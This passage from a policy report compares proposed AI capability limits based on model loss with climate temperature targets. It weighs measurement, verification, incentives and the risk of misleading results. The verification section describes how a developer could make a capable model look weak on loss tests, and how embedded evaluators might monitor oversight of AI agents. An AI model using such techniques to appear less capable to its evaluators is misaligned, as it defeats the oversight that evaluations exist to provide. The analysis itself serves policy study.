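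These are the only numerical commitments in any of the documents, and they restrict one company's timetable, not what its models can do. One advantage is that an evaluator inside the company could check them with a calendar. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Amodei himself says one advantage of a coordinated slowdown is that companies would not have to give up their commercial position.

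### How far the comparison with climate holds

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison below between these proposals and temperature limits is this report's own analysis, though the facts about each have sources.

| | Warming | AI capability, measured by loss |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Several research groups publish estimates | Each company tests its models on its own code |
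| Link to harm | About 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, and expert ratings of the risks at each temperature | Models with the same loss differ widely in capability |
| Stock that people can budget | Total CO2 emissions | None |
| Actors | Nearly 200 governments | A few leading companies, in at least two countries |
| Verification | Fuel statistics and measurements of the air | Company reports and evaluators whom companies admit |
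| Time | A little over three years of emissions left for 1.5°C | Under five months from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2026 rate |
| Reversibility | Slow and partial, by removing CO2 | Easy for a model kept in-house, impossible for one that others have copied |

The difference in measurement looks easier to fix than the others. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new text, test every company's models on it and measure loss per character. The link to harm is a deeper problem. Climate scientists can use TCRE to convert tonnes of emissions into degrees of warming, and the burning embers show how experts think risks grow with each degree. AI developers would need a similar conversion from loss to capability, which Kaplan's figures show is loose. They would also need one from capability to harm, which depends on who uses a model and what safeguards surround it.

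This uncertainty also weakens the incentive to cooperate, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can tell which abilities will appear at which loss, a company has little reason to think that stopping at a loss of 0.70 rather than 0.69 will prevent a disaster. The games don't show whether a handful of companies that talk constantly would do better than the students in Magdeburg who played them.

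An agreement on AI capability would be simpler in one way, because capability doesn't add up to a shared total as emissions do. Countries have to divide a carbon budget among themselves, but one company's model reaching 0.75 doesn't reduce what other companies are allowed, so they could all accept the same limit without deciding on fair shares. However, the limit would bind the leader first and let the others catch up, so a leading company would want a loose limit, or one on a measure where it was behind.

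Having fewer actors should also make bargaining easier. OpenAI published its scores on 22 November and Anthropic followed within two weeks, whereas island states campaigned for seven years to get 1.5°C into a treaty. But no Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and a company outside an agreement could gain a lot by ignoring it. A single developer that refuses to cooperate might be the one that builds a dangerous model, whereas a small country that refuses to cooperate on CO2 adds only its own emissions.

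Verification is harder than with CO2 because a developer can make a capable model look weak. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A company would use a subtler method. Evaluators with access to the training process might notice, but companies decide who gets that access unless a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators also monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators could check some of these against company records without relying on a test that the model takes.

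A company that passes a limit by mistake can switch the model off, which is far easier than taking CO2 out of the air, but its researchers will still know how they built it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that a limit on models lets better methods accumulate unused, so capability could jump when the limit ends or somebody steals the methods. He would rather cap computing power or delay the release of models.

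### The case for an early number

Governments put 1.5°C in a treaty before scientists had studied it properly. That limit then led to research, net-zero laws and court rulings based on it. Companies that agreed on a loss limit in 2027 would have a similar reason to build the common test they now lack, and they could add better measures later. If they wait for a measure that everyone accepts, the leading models may pass every limit under discussion before they agree on one.

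Loss also has a practical advantage over compute. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers it much better because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A loss of 0.70 would make a good focal point by Schelling's standards because it is a round number, it lies at the start of the window that worries Pachocki, and OpenAI had not reported reaching it as of late November. Other companies could not use this number directly because its scale is based on OpenAI's code, but a shared test would have its own round numbers.

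### The case that it would mislead

If companies had adopted a loss limit in 2023, just below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI's main models would have stayed close to it until late 2025 while becoming much better at mathematics, programming and acting on their own. Anyone watching the loss would have concluded that little was happening. A temperature limit can't fail in this way, because thermometers still measure the warming from emissions that are missing from the accounts.

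Company climate targets are a closer parallel. Bjørn and colleagues found that most of the cuts firms reported in emissions from purchased energy came from renewable energy certificates. The firms had followed the rules, which let them improve the figure without changing much else. A cap on loss would encourage the same behaviour, and companies might move the work into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risks may be greater. Regulators and the public might also relax because the companies were keeping to a limit.

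The milestones could also be misleading. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon. Without an agreed test, each company would have to judge, when its next model was ready to train, whether its own monitoring was good enough.

These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also included "other measurements". Those could cover reinforcement learning, and the additional measures that Kaplan wants are reasonable candidates. But each would need its own test and threshold, and a company near a threshold would have a reason to dispute the measurement. Publishing loss scores is less contentious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now done it, and Mowshowitz wants Google and the other leading developers to do the same.
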